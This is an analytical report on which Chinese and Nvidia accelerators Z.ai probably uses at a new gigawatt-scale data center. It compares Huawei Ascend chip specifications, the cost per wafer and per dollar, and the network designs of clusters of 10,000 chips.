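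China's cloud companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before US rules tightened, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5 on Nvidia chips rented from a Chinese provider. The filings are therefore compatible with the Nvidia traces in the technical report.

Renting also means that Z.ai may not have been alone in choosing the chips at the new site. Some Chinese cloud companies have their own chips. Huawei's cloud runs on Ascend, and Baidu's uses chips from its semiconductor subsidiary, Kunlunxin. If one of these companies built the site and leases it to Z.ai, the site probably uses that company's chips.

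The proceeds of the Hong Kong listing would have covered only a small part of a gigawatt of chips. The Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* puts the net proceeds at about HK$4.9 billion, of which HK$2.84 billion was still unspent on May 29, 2026. Z.ai had therefore used about HK$2.1 billion, or US$260 million, less than two months before Bloomberg's story. If all of it had gone into chips and servers, it would have covered 10,000 chips at US$26,000 each, a conceivable price for an accelerator with its share of a server, but 200,000 chips only at US$1,300 each, which is too low. Money from the later share sale or from a landlord could have paid for more.

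Z.ai is also seeking a second listing, in Shanghai, to raise another 15 billion yuan (about US$2.2 billion). It may therefore not have paid for most of the site's chips yet, and the supplier of the first 10,000 will not necessarily supply the rest.

### XCore Sigma

Z.ai completed its purchase of the software company XCore Sigma on July 21, 2026. XCore Sigma came out of the compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, according to Securities Times (证券时报). It makes compilers, which translate a model's code into instructions for a particular chip; runtimes, which manage the chip's memory and the order of its tasks while the model runs; and inference engines, which organize prompts from many users.

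Z.ai's work on GLM-5 shows why it would want such a company. The Ascend version alone needed several hand-written kernels, two modified inference engines and its own number formats. Chips from the other six vendors use different instructions, so they need their own versions, and Z.ai has to redo the work whenever it changes the model's design. A good compiler can generate much of this code automatically.

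The purchase makes a mixed fleet of chips easier to run, and would be odd for a company that planned to use only Huawei chips. But it does not show that this site is mixed, because Z.ai also needs the software for customers who run GLM on their own hardware and for renting from clouds with different chips.

July reports by 钛媒体 and 证券时报 linked the data center to large-scale training, and XCore Sigma's software to cheaper inference and faster deployment on mixed chips. This division makes technical sense because engineers prefer identical chips within a training job, but can serve a model on groups of chips that differ from one another. If the first 10,000 chips at the site form a training cluster, they probably come from one maker. Z.ai's later deployment of GLM-5.3-Flash on more than 100,000 Chinese chips could more easily have used chips from several makers.

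### A chip of Z.ai's own

Rising demand and US export controls have also led Z.ai to consider designing a processor, according to a 2026 report in The Information by Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa, who cited three people with direct knowledge of the plan. Two of the three said Z.ai had made preliminary inquiries with Chinese chip design firms about a processor optimized for running its models. It had not yet chosen a designer.

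A custom Z.ai chip cannot be among those at the site in July 2026, because designing a new accelerator and bringing it to production usually takes years, and Z.ai had not begun. Z.ai could install custom chips in some of the empty halls later, probably for serving, the use it had in mind. The plan also suggests that Z.ai does not expect existing suppliers, including Huawei, to meet all its needs.

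### Ranking the candidates

The table ranks the makers by how likely each is to have supplied the chips that were in place in July 2026.

| Maker | Z.ai's known work with its chips | Likely role at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Trained GLM-Image; adapted GLM-5, with a detailed published account | Main supplier |
| Cambricon | Adapted GLM-5; closer cooperation since the US listing of January 2025 | Second supplier, or supplier of serving chips |
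| Kunlunxin, Moore Threads | Adapted GLM-5; mentioned in Z.ai's statement at the launch | Small share, if any |
| Hygon, MetaX, Enflame | Adapted GLM-5 | Small share, if any |
| Alibaba | Not among the seven vendors for GLM-5 | Unlikely |

Huawei comes first mainly because of its GLM-Image training project with Z.ai. None of the other six vendors has a comparable project on record. Huawei can also supply chips in large numbers: it shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so a first batch of 10,000 would have been a little over 1 percent of that total.

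Cambricon is the most plausible alternative. Invezz specifically names it as a company Z.ai has worked with since the US listing, and reports that Cambricon planned to more than triple its production of AI chips in 2026. Cambricon could therefore have supplied a cluster of 10,000 chips, but there is no public evidence that Z.ai has trained a model on its hardware. Ranking the remaining five vendors on Z.ai's list is close to guesswork, though Kunlunxin would move up if Baidu turned out to own or operate the site.

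At least some of the chips at the site are very likely Huawei's, and Huawei likely supplied most of those installed by July. The evidence is circumstantial, since neither Huawei nor Z.ai has confirmed a sale, and it covers only the first 10,000 or so chips. A single supplier is much less likely for the hundreds of thousands that would fill the site, because Z.ai has spent heavily on keeping its models portable across different chips and every Chinese developer is competing for Huawei's output.

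## Manufacturers' specifications of the candidate chips

Huawei, the most likely supplier of the first 10,000 chips, makes three accelerators that could be at the site by now: the Ascend 910C, the 950PR and the 950DT. The table compares them with Nvidia's H100. Computing speeds are in petaFLOPS, and link speeds are the total for both directions.

| Chip | FP4 | FP8 | BF16 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Available |
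|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | no | no | about 0.78 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.78 TB/s | early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950PR, 28 cores, on the Atlas 350 card | 1.56 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | up to 0.42 TB/s | March 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 2.01 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | planned for late 2026 |
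| Ascend 950DT in Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinet | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1.7 TB/s | September 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 | no | 1.98 | 0.99 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 2022 |

Most of the 950 figures come from Huawei's white paper on the chip, which Lockwood summarizes in public notes on AI hardware. The 910C's memory and link figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Its speed, 0.78 petaFLOPS, is calculated from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a Huawei keynote speech in which Xu (2025) gave 300 petaFLOPS for a system of 384 chips. Xu did not name the number format, but it is probably 16-bit, because Alderson's blog post *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* puts the chip at about 1.6 petaFLOPS in INT8, and 8-bit arithmetic usually runs at twice the 16-bit speed.

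The two 950DT rows differ because Huawei sells the chip in several grades. Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 chips at 114.1 petaFLOPS in FP4, or 1.78 per chip, which is the speed of the 32-core grade. Its figures for the Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs, work out to 1.56 petaFLOPS per chip, the speed of the 28-core grade. Both products have 96 GB of memory per chip. An estimate based on the keynote's 2 petaFLOPS and 144 GB per chip would therefore overstate the cabinet's speed by about 12 percent and its memory by 50 percent.

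Alderson puts the 910C's power draw at roughly 600 watts, and TrendForce gives the same figure for the Atlas 350 card, compared with 700 watts for an H100. For the 950DT, Huawei's product pages list power only for whole systems. The 64-chip cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per chip, and the eight-chip server draws at most 14.5 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. These totals include processors, memory and other parts, so they are not directly comparable with the 700 watts of a bare H100.

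### Smaller dies

The 950 is a newer design than the 910C but is slower in BF16 because it has less silicon. Epoch AI puts the 910C's two logic dies at about 665 square millimeters each and the 950's two at about 400 each.

Huawei probably accepted this to get more working chips from each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints its dies. Defects occur more or less at random across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's illustration, if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density.

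At that density, about 18 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies would work, and 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter ones. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for roughly 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller, ignoring waste at the edges. Each wafer would therefore yield about 19 working large dies, enough for nine 910Cs, or 62 working small ones, enough for 31 Ascend 950s. Each 950 is about 30 percent slower than a 910C in BF16, but a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much BF16 computing as a wafer of 910Cs. The 70 percent is an assumption, so the finding that 950s provide more computing per wafer is more reliable than the estimate of how much more.

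Yield matters more for the 950 because of who makes it. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to depend much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the 950. SMIC's process is less mature. (Lockwood's notes attribute the 910C's dies to SMIC as well; Huawei may have used both.)

The calculation also counts every defective die as unusable, which is too strict. Chipmakers commonly switch off a faulty core and sell the chip at a lower grade. The 950 has 36 cores, and Huawei sells it with 36, 32 or 28 of them working, so Huawei can presumably use many imperfect dies. That would explain why Huawei's own cabinet uses the 32-core grade.

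### Slow memory for the 950PR

The 950PR and 950DT differ mainly in the memory that Huawei packages with their shared compute die. Xu described the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM in the usual sense. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM's dense wiring, and the chip has half the 910C's memory bandwidth for the same capacity. Both would fit memory closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type that China's largest memory maker, CXMT, could already produce in quantity in early 2026.

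This memory is fast enough for prefill. The 32-core 950PR can do 0.92 million billion FP8 operations per second while reading 1.6 trillion bytes, or about 570 operations per byte. Each FP8 weight takes up one byte and is used in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The chip therefore has to process nearly 290 tokens each time it reads a weight to keep its arithmetic units busy. A prompt of several thousand tokens provides more than enough. During decode, each user normally contributes one token per pass, so the chip would need nearly 290 users at once. It would need many more for a mixture-of-experts model such as GLM-5, because each token uses only a few of the experts.

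The 36-core 950DT has to process only about 130 tokens per weight, which is why Xu assigned it to decode and training. The 950PR has almost the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth as the H100, which performs about 590 operations per byte and which many companies use to train and serve models. The 950PR has roughly half the H100's FP8 throughput and half its bandwidth. It could also be used for training, though it would lose time on steps that read a lot of data and calculate little, such as updating the weights.

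### Number formats

According to Tom's Hardware, the 910C supports FP32, HF32, FP16, BF16 and INT8, but not FP8. A chip multiplies at full speed only in formats for which it has circuits, and INT8 circuits cannot handle FP8, which uses some of its bits as an exponent to cover very small and very large values. The 910C lacks FP8 most likely because it is an upgrade of a design that Huawei launched in 2019, before AI developers used the format. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, also lacks it.

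An operator must convert an FP8 model to either BF16 or integers to run it on a 910C. Converting to BF16 is simple but doubles the model's size, so GLM-5's 744 billion weights would fill the memory of 12 chips instead of six. Integers keep the model small and fast, but using them requires the method Z.ai worked out for handling extreme values in GLM-5.

This does not disadvantage developers who train in BF16, for whom the 910C is still Huawei's fastest chip. Epoch AI's conversion to H100-equivalents also puts the older 910C ahead, at about 0.8 of an H100 compared with 0.5 for the 950, because Epoch AI rates the 910C on 16-bit arithmetic and the 950 on FP8.

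The 950 adds support for FP8, FP4 and HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, which Xu said is nearly as precise as FP16. It also reads memory in blocks of 128 bytes, compared with 512 on the 910C. When a program needs only 128 bytes from each of many scattered places, the 910C wastes three quarters of the bandwidth used for those reads. GLM-5's sparse attention reads memory this way, so the model may gain more from the 950 than the peak speeds suggest.

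Another change makes the 950 easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers. The 950 can also run many small threads in parallel, which is the programming model Nvidia's CUDA uses. Epoch AI notes that Huawei devoted die area to this even while shrinking the die.

### How far behind Nvidia

The size of Nvidia's lead varies widely by specification. The multiples in the table are relative to the 36-core 950DT. Rubin's speed is Alderson's approximate figure. The other Nvidia figures are from Epoch AI, with the link speeds doubled to count both directions.

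| Specification | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 2 petaFLOPS | 13.5 petaFLOPS (6.75×) | about 35 petaFLOPS (17.5×) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s (2×) | 22 TB/s (5.5×) |
| Link speed | 2 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s (0.9×) | 3.6 TB/s (1.8×) |

The B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, does FP4 arithmetic 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT and 7.6 times as fast as the 32-core grade in Huawei's cabinet. But FP4 is used mainly for serving models, and memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of decode. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. The 950DT has a slightly higher specified link speed.

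For training, the H100 is a more useful comparison, because FP8 and BF16 matter more than FP4. The 950DT is rated at 1.03 petaFLOPS in FP8, 52 percent of the H100's 1.98. This slightly overstates the 950DT's relative performance, because Huawei counts both its cube cores, which multiply large tables of numbers, and its vector cores, which do simpler arithmetic. Nvidia counts only the equivalent of the cube cores.

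Huawei's figures are enough to separate the cube cores' throughput from the vector cores'. The cube cores run FP8 at twice their 16-bit speed, and the vector cores apparently add the same amount to both ratings. Subtracting the 16-bit rating (547 teraFLOPS, or thousandths of a petaFLOPS) from the FP8 rating (1,034) therefore gives the cube cores' 16-bit throughput, 487, which leaves 60 for the vector cores. If the cube cores run FP4 at four times their 16-bit speed, the same split gives an FP4 rating of 2,008, almost exactly Huawei's 2,007. In FP8 the cube cores reach about 974 teraFLOPS, or 49 percent of an H100, and those in the 32-core grade reach about 44 percent. The 950DT's memory bandwidth, however, is 19 percent higher than the H100's.

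The B300's lead over the 950DT is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI takes about $40,000 as the price of a B300 and assumes $20,000 for a 950DT, which has no authoritative price. At those prices, the B300 delivers 0.34 teraFLOPS of FP4 per dollar, 3.4 times the 950DT's 0.10, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. If a 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would deliver about five times as much FP4 compute and 50% more memory bandwidth per dollar. As a rough check on the assumed price, Lockwood's notes list a 384-chip 910C system at $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including servers and network. These prices do not apply to Z.ai, which cannot legally buy a B300 without a US license.

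### The other Chinese makers

Alderson writes that the other Chinese makers are widely believed to be no further ahead than Huawei. If so, the Ascend figures are a rough ceiling for the other seven companies' chips, but confirming this would require their data sheets.

Enflame (燧原科技), one of the seven, has given investors little information for comparing its chips with others. Its *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告*, which answers questions that the Shanghai exchange sent in February 2026, contains a detailed table of chip specifications. The table gives the power, speed, memory and links of Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but describes Enflame's own L600, a chip for training and serving, only as being at a leading domestic level.

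According to the filing, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Alibaba's T-Head build general-purpose graphics processors like Nvidia's, while Huawei, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Enflame build chips specialized for AI. A specialized chip can have the most common AI operations built into its circuits, which saves power, but programs written for Nvidia hardware need more rework to run on it. Moore Threads and MetaX offer software compatible with CUDA, so developers can move to their chips with less effort.

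This favors the graphics-style chips, since Z.ai appears to have trained on Nvidia hardware in the past. The advantage is probably small by now, because Z.ai has already done the harder work for Ascend.

### Which chips could have been there in July

中财网's figure of at least 10,000 installed chips dates from July 21, 2026, so a chip that Huawei was not yet shipping in quantity by then cannot account for it.

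Huawei could easily have supplied 910Cs by then. It had sold them since early 2025 and planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), which repeats a Bloomberg report. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 large 910C systems. Fewer than 30 such systems would have provided Z.ai's first 10,000 chips.

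The data center could also use the 950PR. Epoch AI dates the chip's mass production to the first quarter of 2026, and the Atlas 350 card, which uses it, went on sale on March 20. The card would be a poor choice for training because its direct links to the other cards in a group of four carry 318 gigabytes per second in total, about a sixth of what the chip can handle. Huawei also planned to sell the 950PR in servers with the full link bandwidth, which would suit a training cluster better.

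The 950DT came too late, since both launch dates given for it fall after Bloomberg's story. Xu had promised it for the fourth quarter of 2026, and Huawei's *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), a slide deck from April, still gave that date. In June, WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported that it would launch in August instead.

The first installations came later still, in September, when Huawei and China Telecom opened a cluster in Shanghai that can hold up to 1,024 of the chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei Cloud planned to start selling access to 1,024-chip Ascend 950 clusters on September 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Z.ai may have had samples in July, but it is very unlikely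 to have had ten times as many chips as the Shanghai cluster two months before that cluster opened.

Enflame's L600 is almost as doubtful a candidate. In its filing, the company describes the chip as about to enter mass production in one place and as already shipping in another, so it was probably shipping in small numbers that spring.

If the July chips were Huawei's and meant for training, they were most likely 910Cs. The 910C is about 60 percent faster in BF16 than the best 950PR and has twice the memory bandwidth, and Z.ai had already tuned GLM-5 for servers of the 910C's generation. A site meant for serving could have combined 950PRs for prefill with 910Cs for decode. Given the same dates, hardly any of the more than 100,000 Chinese chips that Z.ai was using to serve GLM-5.3-Flash by late August can have been 950DTs.

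Z.ai can fill the empty part of the site with newer hardware. The 950DT is the obvious candidate through early 2027, but Z.ai has to compete for it with larger buyers, including DeepSeek, which reportedly plans to order at least 160,000. The next candidate is the Ascend 960DT, which Huawei has moved forward from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, and Xu's roadmap lists the 960 at 2 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4.

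If Huawei delivers the 960DT as planned, the chip will match the H100's FP8 speed about five years after Nvidia shipped the H100, with nearly three times the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin would still be almost nine times as fast as the 960DT in FP4. Z.ai's practical choice is between generations of Huawei chips. If the 960 doubles the 950DT's speed as planned, a 960DT will have about 1.4 times the BF16 speed of a 910C and three times its memory bandwidth, but fewer chips will fit in each hall if each one draws more power.

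### What the ratings leave out

A peak rating assumes that every circuit is busy in every cycle, and how close a chip comes to that depends largely on software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference engine and 9,228 with another. That almost fivefold difference is nearly as large as the FP4 gap between the B300 and the 950DT. Huawei's less mature software could widen its gap with Nvidia well beyond the figures above, though good engineering at Z.ai could narrow it.

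Memory size also affects throughput in ways that a specifications table does not show. The memory left after loading the weights holds the KV caches of users' conversations, so a chip with little to spare serves fewer users per pass and generates fewer tokens each time it reads the weights. Alderson thinks this is one reason the 910C would fall further behind Rubin in practice than its specifications suggest. He calculates from the specifications that Rubin has two to three times the arithmetic and bandwidth per watt, but he guesses that it would generate five times as many tokens per watt.

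Alderson's figure for the gap on paper is right for bandwidth, but by his numbers Rubin in FP4 does about 6.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as a 910C in INT8. He also lists the 910C with 96 GB of memory, while Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware list 128 GB, so he probably overstates the memory problem. Five times is still a reasonable guess.

Specification sheets also rarely mention how often a chip fails. Enflame's filing lists a very low failure rate as one of the main differences between training and serving chips, but Huawei's product pages for the 950DT systems give no failure rate. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six failures a day, and any of these failures could interrupt a training run.

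## How 10,000 Chinese chips are connected

No layout of Z.ai's clusters is public. ifeng's account of the Bloomberg story gives their size, more than 10,000 chips each, but doesn't describe their internal networks. If the chips in place in July were Huawei's 910Cs, each cluster could consist of about 1,250 eight-chip servers connected to each other only by a scale-out network, or 27 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems. Either layout could serve GLM-5, which Z.ai has already fitted into a single server, but the choice matters much more for training.

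### CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Huawei's design in detail. Most of its authors work for Huawei. The system has 48 servers, each with eight Ascend accelerators and four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. The servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks hold only network switches.

Three separate networks run through these racks:

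- The Unified Bus (UB) network is the scale-up network. It connects all 384 accelerators and 192 processors to one another.
- The RDMA network is the scale-out network, which links the accelerators to those in other CloudMatrix systems. RDMA stands for remote direct memory access: one machine writes straight into another's memory without troubling its processor. Huawei runs it over Ethernet, a combination known as RoCE.
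- An ordinary data center network handles storage, management and users' requests, through a single card in each server.

Because the networks are separate, saving a copy of a half-trained model to storage does not slow down the exchange of data between chips.

Traffic between servers on the UB network passes through two layers of switches. The first layer is inside each server, where seven switch chips connect to all 12 processors and accelerators. Each of these chips has 16 links to the second layer, which consists of 112 switch chips in the switching racks. A server therefore has 112 links, one to each second-layer chip. Each second-layer chip has 48 ports, one per server, which limits the system to 48 servers, or 384 accelerators. To connect more, Huawei would have to add a third layer or build bigger switches.

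A server's outgoing links can together carry as much as the links inside it, so all its chips can send to other servers at full speed at the same time. According to Zuo and colleagues, sending data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. A 910C's UB link runs at 0.78 TB/s, counting both directions, or 0.39 TB/s for each of its two dies. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for supernodes, puts the connection between those two dies at 0.54 TB/s. A die can therefore exchange data with a die several racks away at about 70 percent of the speed it gets with the other die in its own chip.

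Real programs get less bandwidth than this. When Zuo and colleagues tested the exchange of data between a model's experts, the bandwidth per die fell by about a quarter as the group grew from 8 dies to 256. The exchange was still faster than on Nvidia H800s connected by RDMA.

The UB network also lets a chip read and write the memory of any other chip or processor in the system, as Huawei's xDeepServe team explains in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) contrasts this with a conventional cluster, where an accelerator depends on the processors in its own server and reaches everything else over the slower scale-out network. The xDeepServe team lists Z.ai's GLM among the models that Huawei Cloud serves on CloudMatrix, so GLM has already run on this design in production.

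The links between racks are optical. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 optical modules in one system, or 18 per chip. Each module carries 400 gigabits per second and sits at one end of a fiber, where it converts electrical signals to light and back. The article's subtitle has only 14 per chip, which probably refers to the scale-up network alone. The other four would fit one 400-gigabit scale-out connection per chip that crosses two fibers, one from the chip to a switch and one from there to a second layer of switches. If so, each chip can send 50 gigabytes per second to other CloudMatrix systems, about an eighth of its UB speed. The xDeepServe team says only that UB is several times faster than RoCE.

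### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

CloudMatrix's successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, uses the Ascend 950DT and a newer version of the same protocol, UnifiedBus 2.0. A protocol defines how devices format and address the data they send. UnifiedBus replaces the separate protocols that a conventional server uses between processor and accelerators, among the accelerators, and on the network, so data doesn't have to change format when it moves between them. According to Converge Digest, version 2.0 supports more than 10,000 accelerators in one system, and Huawei is releasing the specification to industry partners.

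Switches are one of the main costs of a large group, and Huawei has worked on ways to use fewer. *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes a network based on Unified Bus that relies mainly on direct cables between chips, with small switches inside a pod (a block of racks) and large ones at the pod level. If 64 chips form an eight-by-eight grid, and each has a direct cable to the seven others in its row and the seven in its column, every chip needs 14 cables instead of the 63 needed to reach all the others directly. Data can then get from any chip to any other within two hops. Most of the cables are short enough to be copper. The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in each cabinet and puts its larger switches in separate cabinets, which would suit such a network.

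Huawei announced the Atlas 950 as a system of up to 8,192 chips. At that size, it needs 128 cabinets of chips and 32 of switches and takes up about 1,000 square meters, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* gives its speed as 8 exaFLOPS in FP8 (an exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS) and its total interconnect bandwidth as 16.3 petabytes per second. Dividing the bandwidth by 8,192 gives about 2 TB/s per chip, which matches the 950DT's link speed. The total is therefore the sum of the chips' rated link speeds, and nobody has shown that a program can move that much data.

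The systems that have shipped are much smaller. In July 2026, *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) described an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips and 256 terabytes of memory. TechNode gives the same numbers for the system behind Huawei's cloud service, with up to 1 exaFLOPS in FP8. At 96 GB per chip, the chips account for only 98 of the 256 terabytes, so most of the memory must be ordinary server memory. The chips can address it over UnifiedBus, but it is far slower than HBM.

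The 8,192-chip version was due in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*, which cites Nikkei. No such unit appears to have entered service by early December, possibly because Huawei does not have enough chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported on September 21 that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. Three days earlier, TechNode had reported that Huawei Cloud would offer its Ascend 950 service globally from November 30, so Huawei may have meant to rent chips to foreign customers but not sell them.

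Huawei may also have concluded that 8,192 chips is more than most customers need. Its next system, the Atlas 960E, supports only up to 4,096. The Atlas 950 matters to Z.ai only for the halls that were still empty in July.

### Sugon and Alibaba

At least one Chinese company besides Huawei can connect 10,000 chips. On July 10, 2026, ten days before Bloomberg's story, the server maker Sugon announced that it had completed the Dawning 8000, which it calls China's first all-domestic AI cluster of 100,000 accelerators. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026) reports that the cluster uses chips from Hygon and others. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to hardware from seven vendors, including Hygon.

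The Dawning 8000 uses Sugon's own scale-out network, scaleFabric. DIGITIMES's *Chinese server maker Sugon unveils 400G AI fabric to rival Nvidia InfiniBand* describes it as a 400-gigabit network with native RDMA, which means Sugon designed it for remote direct memory access from the start instead of adding this to Ethernet. InfiniBand, the network Nvidia sells for large clusters, is designed the same way.

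There is little evidence that 100,000 chips have worked together. Sugon told 陈 that more than 70 applications had scaled to 10,000 accelerators, and the large runs it named were scientific simulations, such as protein folding and turbulence. Three months later, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) described the system as capable of supporting over 100,000 accelerators, which doesn't mean that many were installed. The system is still evidence that a Chinese network other than Huawei's can run one job on 10,000 chips.

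Sugon also sells a supernode, the scaleX640, which packs 640 accelerators into one cabinet. Its 10,000-chip cluster joins 16 of these, for 10,240 accelerators and just over 5 exaFLOPS, according to Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster*. Each scaleX640 therefore provides about 310 petaFLOPS, nearly the same as CloudMatrix's 300. *China's supernode boom sends warning to Nvidia* credits the scaleX640 with a twentyfold gain in total computing power over CloudMatrix, which can't be right. The claim would roughly hold per rack, since Sugon uses one cabinet where Huawei uses 16 racks.

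Alibaba's supernode, PanJiu AI Infra 2.0, has 128 chips. Alibaba and the carrier China Telecom have disclosed a site in Shaoguan, in southern China, with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu accelerators. If the site uses only 128-chip supernodes, it needs 79 of them. Shaoguan has about as many chips as the minimum reported for Z.ai's site, and both sites use Chinese chips. Alibaba is also a model developer, and sharing a site with a carrier, as it does at Shaoguan, is one arrangement that would explain how Z.ai got a gigawatt of buildings so quickly.

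### Ten thousand chips in each design

Unlike CloudMatrix, Nvidia's NVL72 keeps its scale-up network inside one rack, where distances are short enough for copper cables and one layer of switches. Traffic between racks goes over a slower scale-out network, either InfiniBand or Ethernet. In earlier Nvidia clusters, the fast scale-up links covered even shorter distances. Zuo and colleagues note that in the H800 cluster DeepSeek uses to serve its models, these links run only within each server, and 400-gigabit InfiniBand connects the servers.

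The table shows how many scale-up groups of each kind a 10,000-chip cluster needs, and how much of the cluster each chip can reach within its own group.

| Design | Chips per group | Groups needed | Total chips | Share of the cluster in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 | 72 | 139 | 10,008 | 0.7% |
| Alibaba PanJiu | 128 | 79 | 10,112 | 1.3% |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 27 | 10,368 | 3.7% |
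| Sugon scaleX640 | 640 | 16 | 10,240 | 6.3% |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as shipped | 1,024 | 10 | 10,240 | 10% |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as announced | 8,192 | 2 | 16,384 | 50% |

The 27 CloudMatrix systems would fill 432 racks, 108 of which would hold only scale-up switches. The Nvidia cluster would fill 139 racks, plus some for its scale-out switches.

Both clusters depend on the scale-out network to join the groups, but 10,000 chips are too many for a two-layer network of 64-port switches to connect at full speed. Each lower switch uses 32 ports for chips and 32 for links to the upper layer, and an upper switch can connect 64 lower ones, so the limit is 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips. A third layer raises the limit to 65,536 but adds switches, fibers and delay.

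Engineers can avoid the third layer by building several separate networks. In a CloudMatrix cluster, the first chip of every server could join one network, the second chip another, and so on, creating eight networks of 1,296 chips each. To send data to a chip on a different network, a chip first passes the data over UB to a neighboring chip on that network. Clusters of Nvidia chips commonly use the same arrangement. It works well for training because most traffic between groups runs between chips in matching positions.

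### Which traffic stays on the fast links

To see what the size of the group changes, suppose Z.ai trained a model the size of GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, on 64 million tokens per step. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, including the adjustments and the running averages the training method keeps, so one copy of the model needs about 12 terabytes.

A CloudMatrix has 49 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough for a whole copy with plenty left for intermediate results. Patel and colleagues report that this is 3.6 times the memory of an NVL72 with Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the NVL72 has about 14 terabytes. A copy only just fits in that, and in practice an operator would probably spread it over two or more racks. For simplicity, we assume one copy per group in both cases.

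The heaviest traffic comes from the experts, which sit on different chips in a mixture-of-experts model. Every layer has to send each token to its chosen experts and collect the results. For DeepSeek-R1, which is similar to GLM-5, Zuo and colleagues report that each token takes 7.5 kilobytes out and 14 kilobytes back for each of eight experts. That is 172 kilobytes per token per layer, or 10 megabytes per token over 58 such layers. For 64 million tokens on 10,368 chips, each chip sends about 62 gigabytes. Training also runs backward through the layers to compute the adjustments, which roughly doubles this to 123 gigabytes per step.

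The expert traffic takes 0.3 seconds over UB, at 0.39 TB/s, and would take 2.5 seconds over a 50 GB/s scale-out link. At 30 percent utilization, 10,368 Ascend 910C chips need about 6.3 seconds for the calculations in one step, so moving the expert traffic to the slower network could lengthen the step by up to 40 percent. The main benefit of a supernode is that it keeps this traffic on fast links. The NVL72 does this too, as long as the copy of the model fits in one rack.

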